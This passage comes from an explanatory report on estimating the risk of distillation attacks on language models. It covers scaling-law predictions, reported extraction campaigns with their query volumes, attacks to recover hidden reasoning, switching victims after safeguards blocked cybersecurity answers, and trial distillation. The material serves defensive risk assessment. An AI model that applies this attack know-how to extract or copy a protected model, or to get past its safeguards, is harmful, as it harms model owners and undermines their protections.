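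student's loss = L_T + L_T^(−2.549) × [1 + (L_T / (1.315 L_0))^11.1]^(−47.0) × (2,243/N^0.321 + 24,181/D^0.637)^0.764

where L_0 = 1.220 + (3,355/N^0.408 + 18,186/D^0.431)^0.452

Everything after the first L_T is the student's shortfall. The square bracket reduces it when the student is a good learner compared with the teacher, and the last bracket reduces it as the student gets larger or is trained on more tokens.

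Suppose the owner's model has 7.75 billion parameters and trained on 155 billion tokens, which gives it a loss of 2.00. The attacker trains a student of 1.82 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. Then L_0 is 2.25, and the three factors in the shortfall are 0.170, 0.544 and 1.948. Their product is 0.18, so the student's loss is 2.18. The owner can repeat this for other budgets:

| Training tokens | Student's loss, learning from the victim | Student's loss, learning from ordinary text |
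|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.26 | 2.44 |
| 36 billion | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| 128 billion | 2.13 | 2.15 |
| 512 billion | 2.08 | 2.08 |

If an owner considers a copy with a loss of 2.18 damaging, the corresponding budget is 36 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because loss falls slowly as tokens increase. A 1% error in the predicted loss could put the estimate anywhere from about 24 to 56 billion tokens.

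The last column shows how much the victim contributes. With 8 billion tokens, learning from the victim works as well as training on about 33 billion tokens of ordinary text. With 512 billion tokens, it has no advantage over ordinary training, which fits Busbridge and colleagues' finding that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough data.

### What the scaling law assumes about the attacker

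The law's prediction depends on the attack, because it applies to one training method, in which a student is trained from scratch on English web text and learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities at every position. An attacker who sees less of the teacher's output may get a different result. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's most likely token, the students became overconfident, and training on more tokens made this worse.

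The formula's only input from the victim is its loss. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing the teacher's loss. For a fixed attacker, the law therefore gives the same prediction for any two victims with equal loss, so it can't distinguish between models that perform equally well, which is what MRC is meant to do.

The law also predicts how well the student models text, which is closer to accuracy than to fidelity. As teachers improved in the experiments, students at first improved too, but beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. Fidelity, by contrast, fell in every case, as the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew with the teacher's quality. SecurityNet similarly found that a small fixed surrogate did worse against more accurate image classifiers. The distillation experiments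 are stronger evidence that a fixed student can fall behind as its victim improves, because Busbridge and colleagues trained the teachers themselves and varied them systematically.

### Query budgets and skills in real campaigns

To use any such formula, an owner needs a realistic estimate of an attacker's budget. Anthropic described three distillation campaigns in February 2026, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added more in September. The figures and attributions are the company's own.

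| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | Coding by agents, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric |
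| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, later cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | Training data from replayed conversations and coding sessions |

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens, four times the budget in the scaling-law example.

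The number of exchanges can overstate or understate how much training data an attacker obtained. Zhipu used most of its queries in one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the results, but Anthropic doesn't say what share. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, and a count of SenseTime's own queries would miss these.

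Attackers with a pretrained model probably need far fewer tokens than the scaling law implies. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research significantly improved reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figure. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also concentrate a budget on specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. A prediction of average loss on web text is little help in estimating such gains, because a student model could get much better at debugging software while its average loss hardly changed.

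Per-account limits would not have stopped some of this activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, or fewer than four per user on average. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, by contrast, just over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each.

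The choice of victim also depended on the models' safeguards, not just their capabilities. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Anthropic's Fable model, but safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model. A score computed from the models' parameters would not have predicted the switch.

These differences fit the proposal in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) to describe an attacker by a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile, meaning how the attacker interacts with the service. The paper examines antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes a model's answers so that models trained on them learn less, and finds that whether the defence counts as effective depends on the attacker assumed. An owner estimating risk should state the same three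 things about the attacker it assumes. Xiaomi, for example, had a modest query budget but many realistic prompts, because it reused its own customers' conversations.

### Scores for choosing a teacher

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a score that an owner can compute from a language model alone and that has been tested against real distillation. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues judged existing theory "insufficient for quantifying the fundamental limits of model extractability". The closest work addresses a non-adversarial problem, in which a developer wants to know which of several possible teachers will produce the best student.

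One such score is GRACE, from *In Good GRACEs* (2025), which combines how diverse a teacher's answers are with how well they suit a particular student. On maths problems, GRACE correlated more strongly with the student's accuracy after distillation than three alternatives, including the teacher's performance. Choosing the teacher by GRACE instead of by performance improved students by 7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 2% on MATH, a harder set. The most capable model was therefore not always the best teacher, which is another reason not to treat a victim's accuracy as a measure of its risk.

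*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) scores a teacher by the probability the untrained student assigns to its answers. The step-by-step version of this score, LALP, ranked the teachers the same way with 200 prompts as with all 817. The paper then fine-tuned the student on each teacher's answers to see which teacher was best. A simpler version that scores each answer as a whole did worse than random selection when used to pick training answers for a 32-billion-parameter student.

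An owner could use either method by taking a few public pretrained models as likely students and scoring each release candidate as a teacher. This would be much quicker than distilling every candidate. But the owner has to guess which student the attacker will use, and a candidate that teaches one student well may teach another poorly. The published tests also used reasoning tasks and cooperative teachers, so an owner would have to check the ranking against real distillation before relying on it for security.

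### Trial distillation

For now, the most direct way to measure the risk is to distil one's own model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes such an experiment. The company trained two copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's contained what a customer sees, including summaries of that reasoning.

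*OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKDIARIO, 2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Hiding the reasoning seems to matter most against attackers with a lot of computing, so an owner who tested only students trained with little computing could have concluded that hiding it didn't matter.

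OpenAI also measured how often attackers could obtain the hidden reasoning. Automated attacks run by six models recovered the reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These figures measure the service's defences against known kinds of attack, not the value of what an attacker can still learn from ordinary answers.

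To estimate that value, an owner can choose one skill, fine-tune a public model (the student) on increasing numbers of the victim's answers, and plot the student's score against the number of answers. The owner should also train the same student on answers from a freely available model. Suppose the student solves 40% of a set of programming tasks before fine-tuning, 55% after 10,000 of the victim's answers, and 52% after 10,000 answers from the free model. The victim's answers raised the score by 15 points, but an attacker could have gained 12 points by using the free model instead.
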